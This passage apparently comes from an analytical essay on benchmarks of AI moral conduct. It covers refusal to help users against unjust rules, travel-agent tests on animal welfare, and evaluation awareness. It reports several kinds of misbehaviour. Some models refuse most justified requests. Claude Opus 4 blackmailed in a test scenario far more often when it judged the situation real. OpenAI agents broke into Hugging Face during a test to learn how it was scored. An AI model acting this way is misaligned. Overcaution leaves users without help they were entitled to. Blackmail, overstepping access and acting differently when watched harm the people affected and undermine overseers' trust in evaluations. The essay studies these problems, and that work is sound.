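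Gemini 3 Pro wrote the requests, and automated checks removed any where the injustice wasn't obvious. The researchers sent the remaining requests to 18 model versions from seven families, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1. GPT-5.4 then classified each reply by whether it gave advice the user could act on and whether it discussed why the rule might not deserve obedience.

| Replies | Helped against a bad rule | Helped against a fair rule |
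|---|---|---|
| All models and requests | 24.6% | 4.2% |
| Only requests that needed no dangerous knowledge | 40.4% | About 7% |
| Grok-4 | 58.0% | 33.5% |

The models were clearly sensitive to whether a rule was fair, but they turned down about three-quarters of the requests that the researchers thought deserved help. Some of those requests needed information about subjects such as computer security, which a model might withhold for other reasons. With those requests excluded, the models still turned down 59.6% of the rest. GPT-5.4 and its smaller versions were the strictest, helping with 7.7% to 10.8% of the requests about bad rules. Letting GPT-5.4 reason before answering made no real difference.

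Pattison and colleagues regard Grok-4 as merely more permissive, since it also helped a third of the users who wanted to break fair rules. But the gap between its two rates is 24.5 points, slightly larger than the average of about 20. Both rates are worth looking at, because a model can do well on this measure by helping nearly everyone a bit more often.

The main evidence that knowing and doing come apart is that models discussed the case against the rule in 57.5% of their replies about bad rules, and in 56.5% of the replies that then declined to help. From the published percentages one can work out how all the replies about bad rules divide up:

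| | Helped | Didn't help |
|---|---|---|
| Discussed the case against the rule | 14.9% | 42.6% |
| Didn't discuss it | 9.7% | 32.8% |

When models discussed the case against the rule, they helped 26% of the time (14.9 out of 57.5), compared with 23% (9.7 out of 42.5) when they didn't. So the discussion hardly affected the outcome when all the models are counted together, but the pooled figures could hide a stronger link within single models. For example, one model might help freely without discussing anything, while another discusses every case and helps only when the discussion favours the user.

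The figures also don't show that models saw that the rule was unjust in 57.5% of cases. A reply counted as discussing the rule if it treated the question as open, even if it decided that the rule was fine. Two people checked 200 of GPT-5.4's classifications and found that it was too quick to count replies as discussing the rule. Some of the 42.6% may therefore be replies in which the model wasn't convinced that the rule was unjust, or hardly considered the question.

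Declining to help isn't always a moral failure. Suppose a user asks how to hide a child from a landlord who bans tenants with children. A reply that explains how to challenge the ban, but not how to hide the child, counts as not helping, though many people would think it good advice. The model also hears only the user's side, and a careful adviser might want to hear the landlord's side before suggesting deception. The researchers didn't ask people to answer the same requests, so we don't know how often a sensible friend would help.

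Even so, caution alone does not easily explain GPT-5.4's strictness, since the injustice in the study's cases was plain and the model still helped in only around 10% of them. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and this training may have led GPT-5.4 to treat a user's wish to break a rule as sufficient reason to refuse. That would fit the finding that small chat models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. If so, GPT-5.4 may have more analytical competence than its conduct suggests, just as an employee who applies a company policy to every customer may privately think it is wrong.

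### Animals that nobody mentions

In *Blind Refusal*, the user brings up the injustice. A different kind of test includes a moral issue in a routine task without pointing it out. In *Would your AI travel agent book a bullfight?*, Woodward, Tidmarsh and colleagues (2026) had ten leading models act as travel agents with booking tools and recorded what the models bought. The test is called Travel Agent Compassion (TAC).

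According to the UK AI Security Institute's documentation, *TAC* has 13 scenarios, and in each the most obvious or highest-rated option involves exploiting animals. The user never mentions animal welfare. An invented request in the same spirit is "Book us something fun with sea animals on Saturday", with a dolphin show at the top of the list and a boat trip to watch wild dolphins further down.

*Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) explains that earlier animal welfare tests only asked models questions, so they didn't show whether a model that condemns cruelty in an answer will avoid paying for it. The paper reports that agents did poorly on its own test.

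In one published set of results, Claude models chose an attraction that didn't exploit animals about 32% of the time, and about 80% of the time when the testers added a single sentence about welfare to the instructions. Claude must already have known which attractions were bad for animals, or the sentence couldn't have helped so much. Another model's rate rose only from 30.6% to 34.7%, which could mean that it knew less or gave the sentence less weight.

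The jump does not show what was missing before. Claude may not have thought about the animals while comparing prices and ratings, which would be a failure of moral sensitivity. Or it may have thought of them and decided that the choice was the customer's. The extra sentence would address either problem, since it draws attention to the animals and indicates that somebody in charge wants them considered. Examining the model's activations, or its reasoning before it books, might help distinguish the two explanations.

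Despite the paper's title, models reliably avoided bullfights in these results, but they booked elephant rides and marine parks. Bullfighting is notorious, and many writers have condemned it. The harm in an elephant ride is less visible, and plenty of kind people have been on one. So the test partly measures whether a model applies a stricter standard than most tourists do. Someone who thinks elephant rides are acceptable wouldn't count the booking as a gap between knowing and doing. The test also has only thirteen scenarios, so each is worth nearly eight points of the score.

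Faunalytics' *CompassionBench*, an article on a wider set of tests about animals, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 did best overall, although Claude Opus 4.5 had done worst. Some small, cheap models were also among the best, while some highly capable ones scored badly. This modestly supports Bensinger's claim that good conduct doesn't simply come with greater ability.

Faunalytics attributes Opus 4.6's improvement to an explicit instruction about harming animals in Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document describing how Claude should behave. It adds that such rules teach a model to follow instructions about animals, not to understand why their welfare matters. The first claim is plausible but unproven, since two versions of Claude differ in many ways. The second doesn't follow from the scores. People often learn a rule before they understand the reason for it, and a model that booked more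 humane trips might be responding to the rule, to the animals' suffering, or to both. A tester could check whether the improvement extends to harms that the rule doesn't obviously cover.

### When the model can tell it is a test

All of these studies are tests, and a model may behave differently when it believes nobody is testing it. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". Moral vignettes are especially easy to recognise as tests, because real people rarely describe their problems with the important details already highlighted and a choice between Case 1 and Case 2 at the end.

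Recognition alone does no damage. A model that behaves equally well whether or not it suspects a test will get an accurate score. Suppose that a model recognises a share p of tests and mistakes a share q of real situations for tests. If it behaves well with probability g when it thinks it is being tested and b when it doesn't, then:

test score − real conduct = (p − q)(g − b)

A model might recognise 80% of tests as tests and mistake 10% of real situations for tests. If it behaves well in 95% of the situations it classifies as tests and 60% of the others, it behaves well in 88% of tests but only 63.5% of real situations. If it behaved equally well however it classified a situation, the difference would be zero, no matter how good it was at spotting tests. Researchers therefore need to measure both how well models recognise tests and how much this changes their behaviour.

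*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested whether models could distinguish tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources. If one test and one real interaction were picked at random, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. The figure was 92% for people, and guessing would give 50%. Both people and models found the distinction easier when the transcript showed an agent carrying out a task, so giving models tools doesn't automatically make a test more realistic. Models could also often identify what a test was for.

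In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 a blackmail scenario like the one in its steering study and told it to consider first whether the situation was real. Claude used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was in a test. Its belief about the situation may not explain the whole difference, because Claude sorted the runs itself, and whatever made it suspicious in some of them might also have made it more careful. But a difference this large is a good reason not to use a score from an obvious test to predict how a model will act when it doesn't think it is being tested.

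Companies have since replaced the models tested in those measurements, and newer ones could be better or worse on either measure. A more recent case shows how much attention agents can pay to being tested. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed mainly motivated by finding out how the test was scored.

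Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. If a model treats Marta and the injured man as fictional, it may also treat leaving him there as harmless. A bad result can then be as misleading as a good one about how the model would act if it took the situation to be real.

The travel agent test avoids part of the problem, because a model might guess that someone is testing how well it books tickets without guessing that the test is about animals. The UK AI Security Institute restricts access to the scenarios so that they don't end up in training data by accident, but the test's name and purpose are public, and a future model may recognise the test when a dolphin show fits the customer's request too neatly. Testers could check for this by asking the model afterwards what it thought the task was for, and by comparing its bookings with those it makes for real customers.
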